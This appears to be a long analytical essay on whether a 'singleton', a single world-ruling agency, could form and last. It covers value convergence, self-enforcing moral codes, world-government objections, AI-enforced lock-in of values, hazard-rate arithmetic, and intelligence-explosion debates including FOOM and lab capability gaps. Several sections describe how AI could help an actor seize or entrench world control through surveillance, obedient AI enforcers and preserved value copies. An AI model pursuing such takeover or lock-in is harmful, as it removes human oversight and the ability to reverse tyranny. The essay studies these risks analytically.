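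Two agreements on AI from September 2026 are much further from a singleton than the EU is. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force. The United States and China also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios, with the next exchange due by November. Neither agreement creates an agency above the two governments or gives either government the power to stop the other from building whatever it likes. At most, the talks could be an early step towards a treaty with inspections, which would be only part of a union.

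### Convergence on the same values

If all advanced cultures came to want the same things, no state would have to surrender its weapons to another. Bostrom mentions this possibility without saying how likely it is. Cultures might converge because there are moral truths that they discover as they mature, just as chemists in different countries discover the same elements. Trade, travel and shared media might also make cultures more alike.

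Bostrom gives a reason to doubt the idea about moral truths in *Superintelligence*, where he argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If he is right, two civilisations could both become far more intelligent than ours and still want different things.

To act as one agency, cultures whose values converge would also have to want the same outcome for the world as a whole. Two cultures that each value their own glory above everything have the same value in one sense, but it gives them a reason to fight. Francis I of France supposedly said that he and his rival, the emperor Charles V, were in perfect agreement because they both wanted Milan. Cultures that did want the same outcome would also need similar beliefs about how to achieve it. Two governments that both care only about human survival could still go to war if each was convinced that the other's AI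 programme would kill everyone.

Partial convergence of values could still be useful. In Bostrom's example of a nuclear war that favours whoever strikes first, the danger would be much smaller if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few powerful governments might be enough to achieve this. But partial convergence would do little about weapons that anyone could make. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a single person could cause mass destruction with some of them.

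### A moral code that enforces itself

People don't need to start with the same values to adopt a code that favours its own followers. Selfish people may also have a reason to join, depending on how many others have joined, how reliably followers can recognise one another, and how much obeying the code requires them to give up.

Suppose that any dealing between two people is worth 10 points to each of them on ordinary terms. Followers of the code give one another better terms, worth 20 points each, and give outsiders ordinary terms. Obeying the code and checking on others costs a follower 4 points per dealing. If everyone deals with everyone else at random, the average payoffs are:

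| Share of people who follow the code | Follower | Outsider, if followers spot every outsider | Outsider, if they spot only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 40% | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 60% | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| 90% | 15 | 10 | 14.5 |

When only 10 per cent of people follow the code, a follower makes all the sacrifices it requires but seldom gets the better terms, so a selfish person stays out. At 40 per cent, with perfect detection, joining and staying out are equally good for a selfish person. Above that, each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, and the code spreads until everyone follows it. Below 40 per cent, selfish followers leave and the code shrinks.

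If followers spot only half of the outsiders, the rest get the better terms without paying for them, and the tipping point rises to 80 per cent. In general, joining is the better choice when:

**share who follow × chance of spotting an outsider × extra value of the better terms > cost of obeying**

With these numbers, the code can never spread by self-interest if followers spot fewer than 40 per cent of outsiders. This is why Bostrom requires monitoring and enforcement to be feasible enough. Followers might also be tempted to make profitable deals with outsiders on the better terms, so the code has to treat such deals as a breach and withdraw the offender's privileges.

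A code could get past the tipping point if it began in a group whose members dealt mainly with one another. If half of their dealings were inside the group, that would already put them above 40 per cent, even if the group was only a twentieth of the world. Their closest trading partners would then have a reason to join. But a second code could grow in the same way somewhere else. If the followers of each code mostly avoided followers of the other, both codes could last, leaving two blocs.

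A self-sufficient superpower could be even harder to bring in. If the better terms were worth only 3 extra points to it, it would get 9 points by joining and 10 by staying out, even after everyone else had joined. The others could punish it by cutting the value of its dealings from 10 points to 6. Joining would then be the better choice if it couldn't retaliate, but a nuclear power could. For the code to become a singleton, its followers would need to be able to withstand the strongest state that didn't want to join, and at that point they would have something close to a common army.

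### Whether history points towards a world state

Bostrom's main evidence for the singleton hypothesis is the long trend towards larger political units. He cites the journalist Robert Wright, who argued in *Nonzero* (1999) that new technologies keep creating ways for people to gain from cooperating over larger distances, and that political institutions grow to match. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC. There are now about 200. At that average rate of decline, reaching one would take roughly another 2,000 years.

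Carneiro, however, attributed the rise of states to war. He argued that villages did not give up their independence willingly, and that stronger neighbours conquered them where there was no free land to escape to. If he was right, the trend supports predicting conquest more than agreement, and nuclear weapons have made conquering the strongest states close to suicidal.

The trend has also reversed since 1945, as the break-up of empires created many new states. Defenders of the trend can reply that cooperation still grew, because the new states joined more international organisations than any empire did. But most of these organisations lack final authority, because governments can leave or disable them. For example, the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and the body stopped working in 2019. A growing number of treaties shows that states find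 cooperation useful, but it is weak evidence that they will accept a ruler.

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt (2003) bases his prediction on a mechanism, the struggle for recognition, rather than on extrapolation. He argues that individuals and groups want others to treat them as equals with rights of their own, and that nobody's recognition is secure as long as states can attack one another. He expects the struggle to push the world from a mere system of states to a society with shared rules, then to collective security, in which all states respond to an attack on any of them, and finally to a global monopoly on the legitimate use of force, which he considers the only stable end point. Such a world state would need neither a single army nor a central government if its members could reliably act together, so it might qualify as a singleton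 only in Bostrom's broad sense of an agency.

Wendt's argument does not seem to justify calling a world state inevitable. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) objects that he both relies on people's choices and neglects them, and that his claim draws attention away from the conditions that would make a world state possible. Recognition also may not require a common state, since Canada and the United States have recognised each other as equals for generations without merging. Wendt could answer that a stronger neighbour can always withdraw its recognition. That makes the arrangement insecure, but it does not show that the two countries will unite.

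A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. If the chance of a singleton forming were 0.1 per cent a year, and a singleton never dissolved, the chance of having one would be 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 5,000. But other events might be just as irreversible. Humanity could die out, or independent colonies could spread so far that no one could ever bring them under one authority. The argument works only if a singleton is likely to form before any such event.

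### Objections to world government

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant preferred a league of independent republics to a world state, which he feared would become a "soulless despotism". People who dislike their government today can sometimes move abroad, but under a world government they would have nowhere to go. Countries would also have less control over how they are governed. In a world parliament with seats allocated by population, India and China together would have more than a third of the seats, and most countries would have less than 1 per cent each.

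Supporters can reply that a world government need not do much. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes renewed scholarly interest in the idea, with some writers favouring a formal world state and others a much looser system. A federation could limit itself to weapons of mass destruction and a few other dangers, and leave schools, religion and most taxes to its members. It could also give small countries extra votes, as the American Senate does for small states.

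The limits would be hard to guarantee, because a world government strong enough to disarm any member would also be strong enough to ignore its constitution, and no outside power could stop it. Its own courts, voters and officials would have to hold it back, and if they failed, the damage might be permanent. Dividing control of the armed forces among several bodies would help, but it would also slow the government's response to a real threat. The objection from liberty therefore remains serious even for a minimal world government.

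Kant also doubted that a world state could work, because he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. This was a reasonable worry when a letter took months to cross an ocean, but modern communications have largely solved the problem. India now governs more people than lived on Earth in Kant's day. It is harder to see why the strongest states would agree to join a world state. They have the most to lose from sharing power and the least need of protection, and a union without them would not be a singleton. A common danger could persuade them, but the danger of nuclear war has not done so in eighty years.

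## How a singleton could keep its position

An agency that gained control of the world by force, growth or agreement would shape the long-run future only if it kept that control. Governments can end when rulers die and their heirs choose differently, subjects revolt, foreign armies invade, values drift over generations, or natural disasters destroy what the government depends on. Researchers who think a singleton could last expect technology to deal with each of these threats.

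A singleton could last while almost everything else changed. *Lock-in* is a state in which values or institutions persist for a very long time because nothing can overturn them. A world republic that rewrote its laws every decade might lock in little except its own supremacy. A dictatorship with an official creed might lock in the creed as well. Locking in a creed is harder than keeping power, because a ruler can stop believing in the creed and still stay in power.

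### Succession, rivals and revolt

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to remake its subjects' whole lives, could rule the world for a very long time. The worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In extracts on Econlib (2005), an economics website, Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

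He argues that a regime that wants to last must raise successors who still believe in it. If it lets them see richer and freer countries, they may lose their faith, but if it isolates them, it falls behind its rivals. In North Korea, the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice by keeping foreign influence out, and the country is far poorer than South Korea. He thinks a world government would avoid this dilemma because there would be no other country to envy or fall behind.

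Caplan's cases are weaker evidence about how long a government can stay in power. Deng abandoned much of what Mao had stood for, but the Communist Party still rules China. According to *The totalitarian threat*, these governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A singleton that cared only about its own supremacy could therefore be much milder than Stalin's government, and might last longer.

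Caplan thinks the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. A treatment that stopped ageing would be one example, though it would not make a dictator immortal. If his yearly risk of death stayed at 1 in 2,000, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, he would have an even chance of dying within 1,400 years. An AI ruler would not age, and its guardians could restart it from a backup after an accident.

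Bostrom suggests that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might prevent internal challenges from emerging, which could make a singleton "perpetually stable". Surveillance alone would not be enough. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff for some 16 million people, but the government fell in 1989 because its officials would not fire on the crowds and the Soviet Union would not send troops. A government that knows who its opponents are still needs someone willing to act against them, and AI systems might be more obedient than soldiers.

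A singleton would have no independent rivals within reach, so foreign armies would not threaten it. It would still have to prevent new rivals from forming, for instance by monitoring the factories and laboratories where rebels could build weapons.

### Copies of the founders' values

Even loyal successors can interpret their founders' wishes in new ways. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In their scenario, the holders of most of the world's economic and military power set up an institution run by AI and give it the means to defend itself. They claim that this would be feasible but do not predict that anyone will do it.

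The mechanism works roughly as follows:

1. The founders record their values in a mind instead of a document, because no constitution covers every case. The mind could be an AI that understands what they want, or a computer copy of a founder's brain.
2. The institution stores many identical copies in different places. It compares them regularly and repairs any that have changed.
3. AI systems with the same values do the institution's work, including policing and the design of later AI systems.
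4. If a case arises that no one foresaw, or a working system seems to have drifted, the institution starts up an unaltered copy of the original and consults it.

An AI restarted from storage after a million years would have exactly the values it had on the first day. People cannot be stored and restarted, so an American judge today can read what James Madison wrote about the Constitution but cannot ask him about the internet.

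Storage is the easiest part. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its copy, the losses are independent, and the surviving sites replace any lost copies at the end of the year. The institution then loses the record only if every site loses its copy in the same year. With three sites, the chance of that is one in a million per year, and the record has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. A fourth site raises the chance of lasting that long to 99 per cent. Detecting unnoticed changes to a copy requires another technique, such as a majority vote among the copies.

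The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If a war, a software fault or a treacherous administrator had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of destroying every copy at once, the record would probably be gone within 7,000 years, however many sites there were. Copies protect well against random errors but much less well against an enemy who knows where they are.

Keeping the working AI systems faithful would be harder than storing the originals. Developers train the behaviour of today's AI systems into the same billions of numbers that hold everything else a system has learned, so further learning can change its values too. The institution would have no separate file of goals to protect.

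Finnveden and his co-authors note that an extreme institution could forbid any reasoning that might plausibly change its values, which would halt philosophy. That could cause problems, because new technology raises philosophical questions. For example, a government that learned to copy minds would have to decide whether a copy of a citizen has a vote. It could run a copy of its stored original and ask it, but that copy would first need to learn what had happened since the original was created, and doing so might change its mind. The institution could then erase that copy and start another, but it would still have to decide which answer to accept.

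The scheme also assumes that the founders can give an AI the values they intend, which no developer can yet do reliably. If they made a mistake, the copies would preserve it too.

### The odds of lasting a million years

Suppose a singleton has the same chance of collapse every year. If that chance, its *hazard*, is *h*, the chance that it survives for *t* years is:

**(1 − h)^t ≈ e^(−h × t)**

Setting this to one half and *t* to a million gives *h* = 0.693 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 7 in 10 million per year.

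| Yearly chance of collapse | Time it has an even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 0.004% | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | 37% | practically none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 in 10 million | about a million years | 99.9% | 50% |

The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. A singleton would need a hazard more than 10,000 times lower than the one in the top row of the table to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

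That figure must also cover all causes of collapse combined. If succession, revolt, new rivals, drifting values and natural disasters were equally dangerous, each could contribute only about 1.4 in 10 million. Volcanoes alone might exceed that. One estimate by geologists is that the largest eruptions, which can cool the whole planet for years, happen about once every 17,000 years, or roughly 59 times in a million years. If each had a 1 per cent chance of bringing the singleton down, its chance of surviving them all would be only 55 per cent. It would need protected supplies of food and energy, or settlements away from Earth.

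The historical record is too short to measure an annual risk of collapse as low as 7 in 10 million. If 200 states had existed throughout the 5,000 years of recorded history, they would have accumulated a million state-years, and the expected number of collapses at that rate would be less than one. Thousands of real states have collapsed. None of them had AGI or ruled the whole world, so their record shows how far technology would have to lower the risk, but doesn't rule out that it could.

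A constant hazard is probably a bad simplification. The danger might be greatest in the early years, while the agency still had armed opponents and untested machines, and fall sharply once it had dealt with both. It could also rise at times, such as when the agency replaced its AI systems with much more capable ones or sent out its first interstellar ships.

Uncertainty about the hazard matters even more. Suppose a kind of singleton has a 90 per cent chance of being fragile, with an annual hazard of 1 in 100, and a 10 per cent chance of being very stable, with an annual hazard of 1 in 10 million. The average hazard in the first year is 0.9 per cent. If that rate stayed constant, a singleton would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. The true chance is about 9 per cent, almost entirely because this kind of singleton may be very stable. A one in ten chance that the mechanism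 in *AGI and Lock-in* works is therefore enough reason to take very long-lived singletons seriously, even if most attempts would fail quickly.

### The wise-singleton threshold

A singleton would not have to be especially capable to last that long. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a *wise-singleton sustainability threshold*. A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton with them could settle and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and careful about *existential risks*, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

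*Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, reports that the threshold seems low to Bostrom and that human intelligence would already be enough. Unlike a state with rivals, a singleton could safely grow slowly and make up for limited intelligence by taking more time. An economy that grew by only 0.1 per cent a year would double every 693 years, and 100,000 years of such growth would multiply it by about 10^43, far more than the solar system could support. A singleton growing at that rate would reach physical limits, or have to expand into space, long before then.

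Bostrom estimates that ships travelling at half the speed of light could eventually reach about 6 × 10^18 stars. According to the summary, his lower estimate is that the accessible matter and energy could support 10^85 computing operations, enough to run 10^58 human lives on computers at 10^27 operations per life.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the summary, doubts Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a similarly large gain in power. He says that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without giving any animal comparable power. This is a good objection to the idea that a clever machine would easily take over the world, but it does little to weaken the claim about the threshold, which requires no more than human intelligence and assumes that the agency has already taken over.

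The argument is weakest in assuming that the singleton would be wise. A singleton growing at 0.1 per cent a year would need a very low hazard for tens of thousands of years. At an annual hazard of 1 in 1,000, its chance of lasting even 20,000 years would be about two in a billion. The threshold shows that a lack of technical ability would be unlikely to stop a careful agency without rivals, but it leaves open whether any agency could stay careful for that long.

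### Distance, colonies and aliens

If the agency spread to other stars, it would have trouble governing them. A message to the nearest star and its reply would take about eight and a half years. If a colony 100 light years away rebelled, the news would take a century to reach Earth. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light would then take two more centuries to arrive, which would give the rebels 300 years to arm.

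The agency could avoid ruling from a distance by sending a copy of itself with every ship. Each colony would then have a local ruler that shared the agency's values and didn't need to wait for orders. This is close to the singleton of shared values that Bostrom's definition allows, but the copying would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If 100 billion star systems each had a local government with a 7 in 10 million chance of collapsing or breaking away each year, about 70,000 of those governments would do so every year.

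Neighbouring star systems would have to suppress each rebellion before it spread. They could do so if attackers had the advantage in wars between stars, but then a rebel system could also conquer its neighbours. If defenders had the advantage, rebels might stay independent permanently, and the singleton would end even though nearly all its territory remained loyal. A cautious singleton might therefore forbid colonies that could govern themselves and send out machines to collect resources instead.

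More settlements would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but not against every danger. If a physics experiment could cause destruction that spreads outward at the speed of light, each new settlement would be another place where someone might try it.

Émile Torres argued in 2018 that space colonies would diverge in biology and ideology and live in constant fear of one another, because no authority could keep the peace over such distances. This picture resembles Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls it largely flawed and unpersuasive, and warns that such scepticism about colonization might delay or prevent human flourishing in space. But even peaceful colonies would end a singleton if they were independent and within reach of one another.

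Alien civilisations would have the same effect if they came within reach. Hanson and three colleagues estimated in 2021 that, if humanity's descendants expand quickly through space, they might meet another expanding civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. The estimate relies on a model of how often advanced life arises, and only one case has been observed. If it is roughly right, aliens would not prevent a singleton from lasting a million years, but they would be a serious obstacle to its lasting trillions.

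### Secret messages and divided rulers

On Earth, a singleton's opponents could use cryptography to organise in secret. Strong encryption can stop a government from reading a message, however many computers it owns. But it can't hide a factory or stop a ceiling camera from recording someone as they type, so it would be less of an obstacle to a government that put cameras in private homes. The singleton could also use cryptography to verify that an order was genuine or that no one had altered a copy of its founding values.

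Members of the ruling agency could also disagree with each other. A parliament has parties, a dictator has ministers, and an AI might run as millions of copies, each with different experiences. Copies with the same goal could still fight if that goal was about themselves. For example, if each copy wanted to be the one in charge, making a second copy would create a rival. Copies that all wanted the same outcome for the world would have less reason to fight, but they might disagree about how to achieve it.

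Such disputes do not always end a singleton. If one faction won a civil war and took over the whole government, the world would still have a single agency at the top. If the factions divided the territory between them, as the heirs of Genghis Khan did, the singleton would end. Dividing power among several bodies to prevent tyranny could also create the opposing sides in a future civil war.

### A singleton that turns bad

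The methods that would keep a good singleton in power would also work for a bad one. Bostrom compares a singleton to putting all one's eggs in one basket. When a single state goes bad, other states limit the harm. They may overtake it, invade it or take in people who leave. Their inventions may eventually reach it, and their success may inspire its people to reform or rebel. None of this could happen under a bad singleton.

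Lasting tyranny could be as great a loss as extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls this an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", Toby Ord's term, in which people survive but future generations have no chance of a good life. An essay on LessWrong argues that a world government would reduce most large existential risks, but that a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be one.

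On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. In his chapter, he lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He calls the 5 per cent figure guesswork, but the 250-fold difference between the two conditional figures shows how much his estimate depends on competition between countries. He warns that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could cause a worse catastrophe.

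A commenter on Caplan's earlier Econlib post replied that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so a would-be despot would lose the usual excuse for emergency powers. But Stalin justified his purges by accusing Soviet citizens of sabotage and treason, and a world government could do the same to its own citizens.

Elections might be a weaker safeguard in a world state than in a nation. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that world government would worsen voter ignorance. One vote among several billion would almost never change a result, so voters would have little reason to study policies that affected places they had never seen. They would also have no other government to compare theirs with.

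Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately keep many societies and regions within it. If one region adopted a ruinous economic system, its people could move to another or copy what worked there. This would protect against stagnation and local misrule, but much less against a central government that turned bad, because the regions would keep their independence only as long as that government allowed it.

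An expiry date, like the one Forethought proposed in 2026 for the constitution of a multinational AGI project, has a similar weakness. It would help only if the members could still force the project to renegotiate when the date arrived. To do that, they would need enough power of their own, such as control over chip supplies, and the project would then not yet be a full singleton.

### Lock-in without a singleton

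Recent work also considers how beliefs and institutions could become fixed when no one rules the world. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop between people and *language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots. The models learn beliefs from human writing and repeat them to users, who then write text that later models learn from. In records of people's conversations with ChatGPT, the diversity of ideas fell suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower. The loop could cause such a fall, but so could a change in who used the service or what they used it for. A fall in diversity also does not show that any belief has become impossible to overturn.

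MacAskill (2025) argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that events in this century could have lasting effects, contrary to the common assumption that the effects of today's choices fade over time. The mechanisms he describes include institutions that AGI enforces, rulers who do not die, people who choose the values of the beings that succeed them, and an advantage for defenders. If whoever held a star system could keep it against any attacker, the first powers to settle space might divide it permanently. Each power could lock in its own values, and no singleton would ever form above them.

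## Why an intelligence explosion might leave many powers standing

An intelligence explosion and a singleton can each occur without the other, so there are four combinations:

| | Singleton | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence explosion** | A company's AI goes from human-level to superintelligent in six weeks, and the company's board uses it to disarm every state. | American, Chinese and European projects all reach superintelligence within a year. Each can defend itself, and none can disarm the others. |
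| **No intelligence explosion** | After a nuclear war, the surviving states give their weapons to a world federation that can defeat any member that tries to leave. | AI improves at a steady pace for decades. About 200 states remain, and the strongest still have nuclear weapons. |

Whether several powers remain after an intelligence explosion depends partly on whether the leading project can keep its gains to itself, how fast others can copy them, and how many suppliers the project needs. A state might also stay independent without copying those gains if its nuclear weapons could survive an attack by a superintelligence.

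### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes explosions by what the AI improves. Each type in the table below adds a feedback loop to the type above it.

| Type | What AI improves | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training data | One company with enough chips |
| AI technology | Software and the design of chips | AI companies, chip designers, chip factories and the makers of their machines |
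| Full stack | Software, chip design and the number of chips produced | All of these, plus mines, power stations and builders in many countries |

Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default, because a company could run the whole feedback loop inside its own data centres. A better chip is harder to keep secret, since the company has to send the design to a factory, most likely in Taiwan, and wait months for the finished chips. A full-stack explosion would spread power across the many countries and industries needed to build new factories and supply them with materials and electricity.

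The more suppliers a project needs, the more likely one of them is to demand a share of the results. Suppose a project has ten suppliers it cannot replace, and each has a 10 per cent chance of insisting on access to the project's best AI. If they decide independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will insist.

But suppliers in different countries don't always decide independently. The United States, for example, persuaded the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China. A long supply chain is a weak safeguard if every essential supplier is in a country the leader can pressure.

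The order in which the loops start also matters. Software can improve without new factories, so any software explosion would probably come first. A company that went through one could start redesigning chips with a large lead. If software progress stalled or soon hit a limit, the other loops could still produce an explosion. Forethought thinks they would start more gradually but could eventually become very fast, and that effective computing power might grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it reached physical limits. If the explosion happened this way, other countries would have more time to catch up, and the leader would need more of them to cooperate.

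### One project against the world

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long online debate about whether an intelligence explosion would happen inside a single project, an event they called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. "Local" means the rest of the world would stay roughly where it was. The resulting AI would be far more intelligent than anything else, and could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop.

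Hanson thinks AI could make the whole world economy grow much faster, and that some places might gain more than others. But he doubts that one project could advance faster than everyone else combined. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario Hanson rejects, in which a small team with resources "tiny on a global scale" finds a big innovation in the design of its AI and quickly pulls ahead.

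Hanson takes intelligence to be the ability to do many different mental tasks. He thinks a mind does them with a great many separate, well-made parts, and that no single improvement makes all the parts better. The rest of the world is also trying to improve its software, and it benefits from better tools too. If a project sells its inventions, others learn from them, and if it keeps them secret, it loses the income that would pay for more research. He compares expecting one project to invent superintelligence to imagining, in the year 1000, that a blacksmith could forge "industry" in his workshop and rule a city with it, when industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

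Yudkowsky replied in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that human civilisation is a much weaker competitor than its size suggests. Few people are scientists, and scientists train for years, work only part of the day and have to explain their ideas to one another in words. An AI project could run as many copies of its best researcher as its computers allowed. He concluded that a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy as much effective computing power as humanity applies to the problems that matter.

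One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a "World Team" on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. If the players had been AIs, the best of them could have copied its skill to the rest. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and said this substantially weakened the game as evidence.

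Even a better example would leave a gap in the argument. Yudkowsky compares an AI project with human scientists, but its strongest competitors in an explosion would be other AI projects, which could also copy their best AI researchers and run them day and night. The inefficiency of human science is a good reason to think AI could outpace people, but it does not explain why one AI project would outpace the others. Yudkowsky recognised that Hanson would ask about a world of many AIs with roughly equal ability. He doubted that comparison was useful because he expected a local explosion, which is the point in dispute.

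Developments since the debate have partly contradicted both men. Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks far too slow. He also expected general ability to require thousands of separately built parts, but a language model learns to translate, write programs and answer medical questions through largely the same training. This makes it more plausible that one discovery could improve many abilities at once. However, the leading developers spend enormous sums on chips, rather than relying on a small team with a clever design, and they have improved their models over many years in full view of their competitors.

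The size of these companies weakens Hanson's objection in another way. He was arguing against a project with a tiny share of the world's resources, but a company with enough chips to run 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, might have a large share of the world's AI research. With that share, it could get ahead without being much more efficient than everyone else. How far ahead it got would depend on how many other companies had as many chips and how quickly they learned what it had discovered.

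### Drexler's AI services

Hanson and Yudkowsky both discussed an AI system that improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether superintelligence would be a single mind pursuing goals. He proposes a model called *comprehensive AI services*, in which AI is a growing collection of systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a document or diagnosing an illness. Together, these systems can eventually do everything a general intelligence could.

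Some of these services would develop other services. For example, a company that wanted a better translation service might use one system to design it, another to collect training data, a third to test it and a fourth to look for dangerous faults. Each would finish its job and deliver the result to people or to the next system. Shah (2019), summarizing the report, explains that automating AI research in this way would produce an intelligence explosion before anyone built a single superintelligent agent.

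In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference on effective altruism, Drexler said that agents would still exist in this world, but as one kind of product among many. The technology that produced them would not itself be an agent. If he is right, an intelligence explosion would not create a machine with its own plans for the world, and many customers could use the same services to strengthen their own positions.

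That removes one candidate for a singleton's highest agency, but people could still fill that role. For instance, a company or government that owned all the best services could refuse to sell them and use them to build weapons. The services would then give it much the same power as an obedient superintelligent agent would. Drexler's picture therefore leads to several powers only if several companies or governments own such services or can rely on buying them.

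The AI industry only partly resembles Drexler's picture. Developers sell the same models to millions of customers and run separate copies for separate jobs, much as he describes. But one general model now does work that he assigned to many specialised systems. Companies also give agents long tasks, including AI research, with little supervision. Developers could split this work into narrower services, but they have a reason not to, because an agent that needs less supervision saves them money.

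### How far apart developers are

So far, leading AI models have soon been overtaken, which suggests that gains don't tend to stay inside one project. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated how long each model led its capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a new model took first place 17 times, and the median leader stayed there for about seven weeks.

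Companies have held the lead for longer than individual models have. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days. But some leads are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it scored 161.0 and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3. The uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide.

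The turnover is also weak evidence about the balance between countries. By Epoch AI's count, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a gap that has ranged from four to 14 months. If the American government brought the leading companies together in one project, how often they used to overtake one another would no longer matter, and their lead over China would matter much more.

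Capability quickly becomes available outside the leading companies through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap at about three months. These figures don't show open models catching up or falling far behind.

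The gap may be larger on abilities that matter for conflict. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with a four-month-old Anthropic model on short cyber tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer attacks. In the institute's earlier tests, the gap was six to ten months.

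A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller gap in capability. GLM-5.2 caught up with those older Anthropic models soon after their release. But in April 2026, between their release and GLM-5.2's, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever observed, so the leaders were already well ahead of the models GLM-5.2 had matched.

There are two further reasons to treat estimates of the gap with caution. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers cannot prepare for so easily. However, differences in how outside companies run the open models might exaggerate the gap on private tests. Predictions by people in the industry are also hard to check. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that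 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on important tests. Amodei may still have been right, because those tests did not specifically measure cyber capabilities.

The evidence favours Hanson's view that advances spread quickly, at least under present conditions. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because he predicted a local explosion at some future point in AI development, not a steadily growing lead before then. Developers could have similar capabilities for years, and the gap between them could then widen once AI did most of the research.

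### Why a small lead could grow

Open models could stay four months behind the leaders while the gap in capability grew much larger. If the leaders' scores rose ten times as fast as now, a four-month lag would mean a gap of about 80 points instead of eight. That is two and a half times the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out 17 months later. But if followers also learned to copy ten times as fast, the lag would shrink to about 12 days and the gap would stay at eight points. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether copying would speed up as much as inventing, which Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about.

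Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with little computing power keep up with the leaders today. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies like these can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train their models on the leaders' outputs. Only their own inventions could put them ahead, but the leaders have more chips to test ideas and more money to hire researchers.

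Followers can copy a leader's methods quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a follower who knows the method may still need three months for a new training run, while the leader continues to improve. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly those who publish their models.

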